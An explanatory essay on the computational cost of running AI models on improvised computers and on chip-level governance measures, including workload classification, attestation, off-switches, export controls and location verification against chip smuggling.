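In *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines*, Woods and Neary (2006) found a way to pick out a symbol without unary encoding. Suppose eight symbols follow the marked one. The system crosses out every second symbol, leaving the first, third, fifth and seventh. A second round leaves the first and fifth, and a third leaves only the first, which is the one it needs. A million symbols take about 20 rounds.

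The same researchers solved the corresponding problem for cyclic tag systems. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, Neary and Woods (2006) showed that this brought Rule 110 within the polynomial bound. Cook, who had proved Rule 110 universal, called the results surprising. Until then, it had seemed possible that the simplest computers had to be exponentially slow.

A polynomial slowdown can still be large. If the original Turing machine takes t steps, *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) puts Rule 110's time at around t<sup>3</sup> log t, and reports an improvement to t<sup>2</sup> log t. For a job of a million steps, these formulas give about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> updates. A computer that updated the whole row of bits a billion times a second would need about 630 years for the first number and under six hours for the second. A machine that ran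 the original steps at the same rate would finish in a thousandth of a second.

These formulas also leave out a constant factor, which multiplies the time by the same amount however large the job is. Theorists ignore it because it doesn't affect how the time grows, but a factor of a million matters a great deal to someone waiting for an answer.

Extra hardware probably wouldn't help much either. Neary and Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is among the hardest problems to speed up by dividing the work among processors. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, there is no general way to skip far ahead, even with a great many processors. A neural network is much easier to divide up, because thousands of its multiplications can run at the same time. Translating it into a cyclic tag system, which handles one bit at a time, would remove that advantage.

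### Language models in Excel and SQL

People have built enough improvised computers to measure the slowdown. Two of them run GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million weights.

*Spreadsheets-are-all-you-need* (Anand, 2024) presents a workbook that runs this version using only Excel's own functions. It has more than 150 sheets and a cell for every weight. Given "Mike is quick, he moves", it takes about 30 seconds to produce the next word, "quickly". The Decoder's *Developer squeezes entire GPT-2 AI model into a single Excel spreadsheet* reports about a minute. The workbook is 1.2 gigabytes, needs a recent version of Excel for Windows, and handles at most ten tokens at once.

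Each token takes about two FLOPs per weight, so ten tokens take about 2.5 billion FLOPs. If Excel does this in 30 seconds, it performs at most about 80 million FLOPs a second.

Alex Bolenok ran the same model in PostgreSQL for a New Year post on the blog Explain Extended (2023). The final query is 498 lines long, according to Willison (2024). On Bolenok's machine, the query took 2 minutes and 44 seconds to add ten tokens to a greeting, or about 16 seconds per token.

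Some of that time has nothing to do with SQL, because the query, for simplicity, reprocesses the whole text for every new token. As the text grows from 7 tokens to 16, that adds up to 115 tokens. OpenAI's original program keeps its earlier results, so it would process only 16. Counting all 115, PostgreSQL performed roughly 170 million FLOPs a second.

Excel and PostgreSQL are this fast because they don't interpret every multiplication separately. Excel's `MMULT` function, which Microsoft has already compiled into machine instructions, multiplies two whole tables of numbers. Bolenok's query uses a PostgreSQL extension that multiplies two lists of numbers and adds up the results in one operation. An earlier version in plain SQL worked but was slower.

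AI developers rely on the same arrangement. They usually write their programs in Python, an interpreted language that is slow at arithmetic, and Python passes the large multiplications to the AI chip. An interpreter can therefore come close to the speed of the hardware if it can call fast arithmetic routines.

### Computers that build their own arithmetic

Other improvised computers lack fast arithmetic. In the game Minecraft, players can build circuits from redstone, a material that carries a signal. In 2025, a player called Uri used these circuits to build *CraftGPT*, a small language model. According to Uri, quoted in GamesRadar's *Minecraft community stunned as mythical player vanishes for 3 years*, the model has 5,087,280 weights, about a twenty-fourth as many as the smallest GPT-2.

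The model takes about two hours to reply on a special server that runs the same circuits roughly 40,000 times faster than the ordinary game. Uri warns that a reply could take more than ten years at normal speed. The model can handle only 64 tokens at once, so a reply needs at most about 650 million operations, or around 90,000 a second on the fast server and two a second in the ordinary game. The replies often wander off the subject or make no sense.

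Dimitri Mitropoulos ran Doom on an even stranger computer, the type checker of the programming language TypeScript. TypeScript adds labels called types to JavaScript so that the checker can catch mistakes, such as passing text to a function that expects a number. The checker can also work out new types from old ones, which let Mitropoulos run Doom without ever running a TypeScript program. The project took him a year and needed 90 gigabytes of memory, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Running Doom in TypeScript with Dimitri Mitropoulos* (2025). In *A TypeScript-types-only WebAssembly runtime*, written under the name dimitropoulos, he explained that he had meant to show why Doom couldn't run there.

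The programmer first built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a set of simple instructions that web browsers can run. Willison (2025) reports that Doom needed 116 of these instructions. The interpreter stores numbers as text made of 0s and 1s, so even an addition, which a processor does in one instruction, takes a series of operations on text.

Tom's Hardware's *Porting Doom to Typescript Types took 3.5 trillion lines, 90GB of RAM* reports that the first frame took 12 days. The checker worked out 20 million types a second, or about 20 trillion altogether. The original game could draw 35 frames a second, which makes the TypeScript version about 36 million times slower, although its first frame includes starting the game. Mitropoulos thinks further work could cut the time to between 1 and 12 hours.

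The first limit on the x86 processor in CSS is memory. Rebane's *x86CSS*, released in February 2026, imitates the 8086, a processor from 1978, and runs ordinary programs written in C. It has 1.5 kilobytes of memory by default. Anyone can increase this before generating the page, but even at one byte per weight, the smallest GPT-2 would need about 80,000 times the default. The real 8086 could address only one megabyte. Rebane gives no speed for the processor but says that code written directly in CSS would run much faster.

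| Improvised computer | What it ran | Reported speed | Approximate operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excel on a Windows PC | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 30 to 60 seconds per token | 80 million at most |
| PostgreSQL on its author's machine | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 16 seconds per token | 170 million |
| Minecraft on a fast server | CraftGPT, 5 million weights | 2 hours per reply | 90,000 at most |
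| Minecraft at normal speed | CraftGPT, 5 million weights | About 10 years per reply | 2 |
| TypeScript's type checker | Doom | 12 days for the first frame | 20 million types, each a different amount of work |
| CSS in the Chrome browser | Small C programs | Not given | Not given |

These speeds reflect how much effort people put in as well as what each system allows. Nobody had a practical reason to make any of them fast. But no design can make an improvised computer do arithmetic faster than the real computer it runs on.

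### Training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations

None of these systems trained a model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on ordinary hardware, and Uri trained CraftGPT in Python, outside the game. If CraftGPT was trained on even 100 million tokens, training it inside Minecraft at normal speed would have taken more than 40 million years.

Large models need far more operations. The training run in the section on bounded languages takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs is about 17 times larger. The time a run takes is its number of operations divided by the computer's speed.

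| What does the training | Useful operations per second | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| An improvised computer | 10<sup>9</sup> | About 3 billion years |
| A fast laptop, programmed directly | 10<sup>13</sup> | About 300,000 years |
| One AI chip | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | About 8,000 years |
| 100,000 AI chips | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | About 29 days |

The speed in the first row, a billion operations a second, is generous, since it is about six times that of Bolenok's query. Even at that speed, finishing the training run in 29 days would take 40 billion copies of the system, or about five for every person on Earth. If better engineering made the query 288 times faster, the most Mitropoulos hopes for with Doom, the training run would still take about 65 million years.

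The figure for one AI chip fits Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. Its peak speed is about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job achieves around 40% of that because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's later B200 is a little over twice as fast. At the same 40%, one B200 would need about 3,500 years and 100,000 of them about 13 days. Newer chips are faster still, and using 8-bit numbers where the model still works well with them roughly doubles the speed. These improvements shorten the times in the last two rows of the table, but one chip would still need centuries.

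The last row also assumes that 100,000 chips work 100,000 times as fast as one. In practice, some chips break down, and all of them have to keep exchanging data. A model with 100 billion weights is also too big to train on a single H100. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.6 terabytes for this model, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it would take at least 20 chips to hold everything.

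The speed of the links between chips matters as much as the number of chips. In the simplest kind of parallel training, each group of chips works on different examples, and the groups combine their corrections to the weights after every step. At two bytes per weight, the corrections for 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes. Sending them once takes about four seconds at 400 gigabits a second, a common speed for links between AI chips. Over a home internet connection of 100 megabits a second, it takes more than four hours, so these transfers alone would take about 500 years in a run of a million steps. Newer methods of training across distant machines send much less data, and developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. A later section considers how far these trends weaken limits on chips.

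Simulation overhead also affects people who already have AI chips. If the owner of 100,000 chips could run only an approved interpreter that made training 1,000 times slower, the 29-day run would take about 80 years. This restriction wouldn't work if the interpreter could pass large multiplications straight to the chip, as Python does, because the owner would lose very little speed. But an interpreter without that ability would also be useless for most legitimate AI work.

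### Running a finished model

Using a model takes far less computation than training it. In November 2026 Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion weights, on a laptop. At 20 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a model of this size on a good laptop, a 1,000-token answer takes 50 seconds.

If its developers trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the training took about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs. The same laptop would need about 5,000 years for that, even at 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. By the rules of thumb used earlier, training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating one. Training on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computation as generating 30 trillion, or 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, regardless of the model's size.

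Limiting how many AI chips someone can buy therefore makes it much harder to train a large model but hardly any harder to use a small one that someone else has trained. The small model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run them on hardware sold for games or office work. To prevent this, a government would have to stop the file from spreading.

Larger models and heavier use still require AI chips. A model with a trillion weights needs a terabyte of memory at one byte per weight, far more than an ordinary laptop has. An AI agent working on a long task might write 10 million tokens, which would take the laptop nearly six days.

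Spreadsheets, mail filters and redstone circuits can all do the arithmetic, so computation as such isn't scarce. But large-scale AI needs a lot of fast computation, on chips with fast links between them.

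## Chip controls that depend on what is being computed

Only a few companies can make the chips that large-scale AI depends on, so many proposals for controlling AI start with the chip. A chip-level control is a limit or check built into a chip or its firmware, or imposed on its sale because of its performance. These controls differ in the information they need. Suppose a government lets a weather centre buy 10,000 AI chips but doesn't want anyone to train a large AI model on them. It could make any of these rules:

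| Rule | What the government has to find out |
|---|---|
| The chips may forecast the weather but not train AI models | What the chips compute |
| No job may use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | How much they compute |
| The chips must stay in the centre's building, under its control | Where the chips are and who holds them |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines how companies that rent out computers could help regulate AI, explains why the first two rules need different evidence. A customer could use a month of chip time for one large training run, for several small ones, or for answering users' requests. All three could involve the same number of operations, so counting operations wouldn't show which job the customer ran.

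A rule that depends on what is being computed is hard to enforce on a general-purpose chip, because no checker can correctly determine what every program does. Regulators can instead look for physical signs of a forbidden job, or ask the operator to prove that the chips are running something permitted.

### Guessing the job from outside

Workload classification means using signs such as power use and memory traffic to infer what kind of job a chip is running. It doesn't require access to the customer's code or data, which cloud companies generally don't inspect.

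A large training run has several recognisable features. It keeps thousands of linked chips almost constantly busy, the chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic goes to the internet. A chatbot's workload rises and falls with the number of users, and it sends answers over the internet all day. In interviews for *Governing Through the Cloud*, cloud companies said they often already collect this kind of information to keep their services running efficiently.

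Training also runs in a regular cycle, because the chips have to exchange their corrections to the weights after each round of calculation. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the chips draw more power while calculating than while exchanging data, and the cycle repeats about once a second.

### What the 95% figure measures

Workload classification is usually said to be 95% accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) presents this figure as the accuracy of identifying AI training across ten neural network designs, but the original experiments measured something slightly different.

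In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published records of 3,430 jobs that trained neural networks on a computing cluster at MIT. The networks were of ten kinds, with 26 variants in all. The records include seven readings for each chip, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, and the challenge was to work out from these which network a job was training.

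Tang and colleagues reached 93% using a minute of readings from each job. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, passed 95% using the whole record. They divided it into 100 or 1,000 stretches and summarised each by the average or spread of its readings.

Telling similar networks apart may be harder than a regulator's task of recognising training. But the data included no weather forecasts or other non-AI work, so the result doesn't show how often a classifier would mistake such work for training. The test may also have been too easy, because Weiss and colleagues split the data by chip rather than by job. Many jobs used several chips, and chips that share a job often behave alike, so some test records may have closely resembled records the classifier had learned from.

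*Governing Through the Cloud* adds that real customers use more varied software and hardware than researchers who run the jobs themselves. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

### Tests against disguise

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against people trying to disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop's graphics chip to the B200. Some runs trained an AI model, others used a finished one, and the rest did non-AI work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier used nine readings taken once a second to distinguish training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy,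 and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work.

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier to recognise them. It learned to catch every disguise it had been shown. A regulator would also face unfamiliar disguises, so the more useful test was to withhold one of the 20 families of disguise from the classifier at a time. The best classifier still caught at least 90% of the training in 15 of the withheld families. In the hardest cases, where the person hiding the training had studied an earlier version of the classifier, it caught between 43% and 87%.

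Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, because the chips left additional signs when they exchanged data. This helps regulators because large models have to be trained on many chips, but the experiments used at most eight at once.

These results also assume that the readings are genuine. A company that owns its chips controls the software that reports the readings, so it could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that the chip would need protected hardware to take and sign the readings.

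An inspector could instead measure the chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Using five seconds of readings, a classifier distinguished training, the use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it hadn't seen before. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power draw when the chip updated the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the rest of the chip has less to do.

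Gargiulo and Kulp tested each of four disguises on a classifier trained only on the other three. The classifiers caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a check for the dip in power raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%. But they designed that check with the fourth disguise in mind, so it may work less well against a new one.

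Kimpson and colleagues propose a single meter for a whole data centre, which would be much simpler to install. In their simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training from most five-minute checks, but the meter still caught 87% of those runs within a day. Nobody has confirmed these figures in a real data centre. The method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so any other job with a similar cycle could set it off.

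### Why disguise is possible but slow

A general-purpose chip can compute the same result in many ways, and a power meter could record a different pattern for each. The pattern therefore depends on how the chip computes the result, which the operator can often change without changing the result. A classifier can learn the new pattern, but there is no limit to the number of programs that compute the same result.

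Disguise usually slows training because developers have already arranged the work to waste as little chip time as possible. A different arrangement tends to add idle time or extra work, or to make the model learn less from each operation. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would stretch a 30-day run to between 42 and 98 days. Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model with the disguises that best evaded their meter, and needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same quality. At that rate, a 30-day run would take 58 to 110 days.

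Rahman and Tajdari argue that part of the energy used in training is unavoidable. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it with a finished model, so it also uses about three times as much energy. An operator can change when the chips use that energy, but can't train without it. This argument applies to the way people train networks today, and a different method might need less energy.

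An operator with spare chips can make up for the time lost to disguising a training run by using more chips. With Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises, it would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many to finish in the original 30 days. A rule against training is therefore more effective when the operator has few chips to spare.

Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from using one. During training, developers now often have a model write many answers and learn from the best ones, so part of the training looks like ordinary use. Even a perfect detector of training couldn't distinguish a model for diagnosing diseases from one for designing weapons, because training either one involves the same kind of arithmetic.

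### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The largest commercial trial of a control based on what a chip computes involved graphics cards. In early 2021, gamers were competing for these cards with people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners repeated one calculation with different numbers in the hope of earning new currency, and a card's hash rate was the number of attempts it made per second.

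In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia would halve the hash rate of its new RTX 3060 card to make it less attractive to miners. Nvidia also launched a separate range of mining processors at the same time. Wuebbling acknowledged that Nvidia's graphics chips "are programmable" and that people keep finding new uses for them, including weather simulation and deep learning.

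The limiter was a simple workload classifier. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Announces GPUs Dedicated to Cryptomining* quotes Nvidia as saying that the card's driver, the software that lets the computer control the card, would "detect specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and then slow it down. When a journalist doubted that this was the whole design, Nvidia replied that the limit wasn't only in the driver, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

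From May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to the rest of its RTX 30 series, except the top model, the RTX 3090. Guru3D's *In the latest driver, NVIDIA removes the hashrate limiter* reports that it slowed all mining that relied heavily on memory, not just Ethereum's, and that developers of mining software soon found ways round it and eventually defeated it completely. Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* points out that this left the limiter with no purpose. Nvidia removed it the next month without mentioning the change in the driver's release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

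The limiter failed even though its task was fairly easy. It had to recognise one published algorithm, and miners couldn't switch to a different calculation because the rest of the Ethereum network would have rejected their results. But many people stood to make money by defeating the limiter, and once one developer had done so, everyone could download the workaround.

Miners also eventually bypassed the limiter without losing speed. TechPowerUp notes that their software had already reached the rate that cards achieved after Nvidia removed the limiter. Disguising training slowed it in researchers' tests, but evading a control does not always slow a computation. If a classifier relies on incidental features of a program, an operator may be able to change them without any slowdown, whereas the extra energy that training needs is much harder to avoid.

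A newer proposal, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), builds the slowing mechanism into the chip itself. The chip reduces AI performance by up to 80% by restricting the parts that store and move data. The change settles within 80,000 clock cycles, or 0.08 milliseconds at a billion cycles per second. A person or another system still has to decide which jobs to slow down.

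### A signed statement from the chip

A regulator doesn't have to guess which software is running if the hardware can report it reliably. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. An inspector sends the hardware a new random number.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if even one bit of the software changes.
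3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and sends them back.
4. The inspector checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved software.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old statement. Nvidia's H100 can produce signed statements about its own firmware and settings, and the computer's main processor has to attest to the program it sends to the chip.

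Attestation is usually combined with protected execution, in which the hardware isolates a program and its data so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter them. Without this isolation, the operator might replace the program just after the hardware signed the attestation.

At the weather centre, the inspector would learn that genuine chips were running a forecasting program the government had already examined. If the fingerprint were unfamiliar, the inspector would learn only that the program wasn't on the list, but could refuse it without working out what it did. Rice's theorem is therefore no obstacle to this check, or to any other allowlist.

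Attestation also has the disadvantages of an allowlist. The forecasters would need approval for every new version of their program. If the approved program were an interpreter, such as Python, the inspector would also have to require fingerprints of the scripts it runs.

Ansari suggests that a developer could also use an approved program to prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, left out a banned set of training data or kept a training run below a limit. Inspectors would study the program once, and a signed statement would then show that this program had produced the result. The developer wouldn't have to reveal its data or the model's weights. Ansari considers this kind of attestation plausible for AI chips, but says it still needs research and development.

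Ansari, citing a 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, says that protected execution on AI chips did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. Researchers have also repeatedly found security flaws in protected execution, including several in Intel's version for ordinary processors. Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud customers who share machines, not for a regulator who distrusts the person holding the chip.

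Attestation also gives no information about chips that don't take part. The weather centre could run its approved forecast on 9,000 chips and train a model on the other 1,000. One possible remedy, listed in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), is to limit how much computation chips may do without attestation. The chips would then need a way to enforce that limit on quantity.

### Proofs of training

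After finishing a training run, a developer could also prove what it did. Ansari describes a method by Jia and colleagues in which the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and records which data it used between saves. A verifier can then pick two consecutive saves, repeat the training from the earlier one, and check that the result matches the later one. The match doesn't have to be exact, because different chips may round numbers slightly differently.

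The verifier can check a training run by repeating only part of it. Suppose a developer trains a model for a million steps and saves its state every 1,000 steps, which divides the run into 1,000 stretches. If the records for a tenth of the stretches are false, repeating 50 stretches chosen at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false record and takes 5% of the original computation. If only one stretch has a false record, the chance of finding it is 5%. The saved states also need a lot of storage. For a model with 100 billion weights, each one could take up more than a terabyte, so the full record would exceed 1,000 terabytes.

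The verifier also needs the developer's data and weights, which the developer may want to keep secret. Some cryptographic proofs avoid revealing them, but Shavit, who adapted the method for regulators, considers these proofs too inefficient at this scale. Shavit instead suggests repeating the chosen stretches on a group of computers that both sides trust. Under this proposal, the chips would also record fingerprints of their weights during training, and inspectors would compare the records from a sample of chips with the developer's account.

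Proofs of this kind can confirm a run the developer has declared, but can't by themselves rule out a secret one. To do that, inspectors would have to account for all the time the chips were working. Ansari reports that the methods are still at an early stage.

### Chips that run one model

A manufacturer could avoid the problem of unknown programs by making a chip that can't be reprogrammed. If the manufacturer built the weights of one finished model into the circuits, the chip could run that model but couldn't train a model, run a different one or forecast the weather. Regulators would only have to approve the model before the factory made the chip.

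The buyer would need new chips to run a better model, and these take months to manufacture even if most of the design stays the same. A mistake in the weights would be permanent. A model with 100 billion weights would probably need several chips, because it has more weights than an H100 has transistors (80 billion).

Buying a machine with only one purpose is risky. When Ethereum mining ended, graphics cards could still run games, but machines that could only mine Ethereum lost their main use.

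A chip that could run only one language model, chosen by the manufacturer, would still be more flexible than a single-purpose appliance such as a blender, because the model follows instructions that users write in ordinary language. For example, if a user typed "dbu", explained that each letter had been moved one place forward in the alphabet, and asked for the original word, a capable model would answer "cat".

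## Chip controls on quantity, place and holder

The government that let the weather centre have 10,000 AI chips can count them, limit how much work they do and check that they are still in the building. None of these controls requires understanding the programs the chips run, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Supporters of hardware controls argue that large-scale computation is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, as Ansari summarises their case.

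A large cluster of AI chips is detectable because it uses so much electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 60,000 American homes. The heat from a site like that can show up on infrared images.

"Excludable" means that suppliers can refuse to sell. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing, but making another chip requires one of the world's most advanced factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns.

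Computation can be measured, so a law can set a threshold for it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs has "high impact capabilities", and the model's developer then has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. But developers supply these figures themselves, and Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check them.

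### Limits on what companies may sell

Since 2022 American exporters have needed a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China. Under the rule of October 2023, a chip needs a licence if its performance score is 4,800 or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, scores about 2,400.

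A threshold is easy to apply, but manufacturers can design products that fall just below it. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as a restricted chip but had slower links. The 2023 rule dropped the condition about links. It also added a test of speed per square millimetre, so that manufacturers couldn't sell the same computing power as several small chips.

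A limit on sales doesn't stop a company from renting chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, tries to close this gap in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will supply "a significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires a licence to send the chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' own data centres in those five countries are exempt if they report to the bureau.

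Most of this rule concerns how much computing power is transferred and who gets it. But the rule on data centres exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. To apply that exemption, someone has to find out what the chips are computing, which raises the problems of workload classification again.

### Meters and slower links

An H100 already counts its own operations, and a manufacturer could make the chip stop when the count reaches a set limit. Ansari considers this the cheapest kind of meter but the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for finding faults, not for resisting tampering by the chip's owner. A stronger design adds a second processor, in a sealed case, that monitors everything passing between the AI chip and the outside world. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down, and neither design has a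 working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter.

A meter also counts only one chip's work, but a training run uses thousands of chips. Suppose no job at the weather centre may use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Split among 10,000 chips, that is 10<sup>20</sup> each, which an H100 performs in about three days. The chip's count doesn't show whether those operations belonged to one big job or a hundred small ones. A weekly allowance of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per chip would be simple to enforce, but it would leave the centre's chips idle for more than half the week, and a job could still exceed the limit by running into a second week. A better system would combine the records of chips that had worked on the same job, counting each operation only once.

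In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" for AI that would prevent training runs above an agreed size, partly by capping operations. They also propose limiting the links between chips so that a chip could exchange data at full speed only with an approved group.

American officials once asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte a second for communication outside the group. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion weights, each exchange of corrections took four seconds over a typical link between AI chips. At one gigabyte a second, each exchange would take 200 seconds, and the exchanges in a run of a million steps would take more than six years. But a weather model spread over thousands of chips also needs fast links. According to Ansari, nobody has worked out a speed limit that would block the largest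 training runs and still allow other large scientific jobs.

### Licences that run out

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI chip. Every block controls a minor but essential part of the chip's work, such as some of its additions, and does that work only while it has permission:

1. When the chip is switched on, each block starts with an allowance of zero and does nothing.
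2. The block produces a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, for example a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is a licence for that block.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance by a fixed amount.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops.

As in attestation, the random number prevents the reuse of an old signature. Petrie chose permission that expires over an "off" signal because a chip in a hidden building may have no internet connection and so would never receive the signal.

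Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Using many blocks makes the lock stronger, since an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Ansari suspects that 40,000 transistors is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks, but blocks of twice the size would still use only 1% of the chip's transistors.

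A gentler version would slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. The 29-day training run on 100,000 chips would then take about eight years. Such licensing has a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Location verification means checking where a chip is. The most promising method uses a server at a known place, called a landmark. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

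Suppose a company sold a chip to a data centre in Singapore, and a landmark elsewhere in the city gets the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. A signal can travel at most 1,200 kilometres in that time, and this one made a round trip, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the landmark. The chip can't be in mainland China, which is over 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

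The chip is probably much closer than 600 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs a moment to sign its answer. The calculation can leave out both delays, since omitting them only makes the maximum distance too large.

A slow reply is harder to interpret, because somebody may have moved the chip or the network may have been busy. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres of the landmark, an area that includes both Singapore and much of China. A regulator would repeat the test, or run it from another landmark, before sending an inspector. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so the test is hard to cheat as long as the secret key stays inside the chip.

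*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that timing replies is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and still precise enough for export controls. Ansari quotes its estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has the protected hardware to sign the replies.

Ansari rated each kind of control by how close it is to practical use. "Near-term" means that it needs engineering but no basic research.

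| Control | What it limits | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Who can buy them | Currently deployable |
| On-site inspection | Where chips are and who holds them | Currently deployable |
| Location checks by timing, in software | Where chips are | Near-term |
| Location checks with tamper-resistant hardware | Where chips are | Requires research and development |
| On-chip counting of operations | How much chips compute | Requires research and development |
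| Off-switches built into the chip | How much chips compute, and for whom | Requires research and development |
| Limits on the size of a cluster, imposed from outside | How many chips work together | Near-term |
| Limits on links, built into the chip | How many chips work together | Speculative |

The strongest controls on quantity are the least developed. Controls on where chips are and who holds them are closer to use, and smuggling has given governments a reason to adopt them quickly.

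### How many chips do smugglers move?

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If every chip matched an H100 and they all worked together, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a week, but they are presumably spread among many owners.

The estimate is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which gives a minimum, and that researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. The total could be twice the known amount or ten times it, depending on whether the known cases make up half of all smuggling or a tenth.

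AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report of a single deal in which more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Such deals are hard to spot because most chips that American companies sell abroad are made outside the US and often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller. Any of these companies can divert them. The Bureau of Industry and Security has few resources for tracking the chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

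Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways to check on exported chips: visits by inspectors, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and electronic location checks, which include GPS and timed replies. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only visits and timed replies passed. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of the over 10 million scenarios they simulated. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timed replies and recommends visits to follow up suspicious results.

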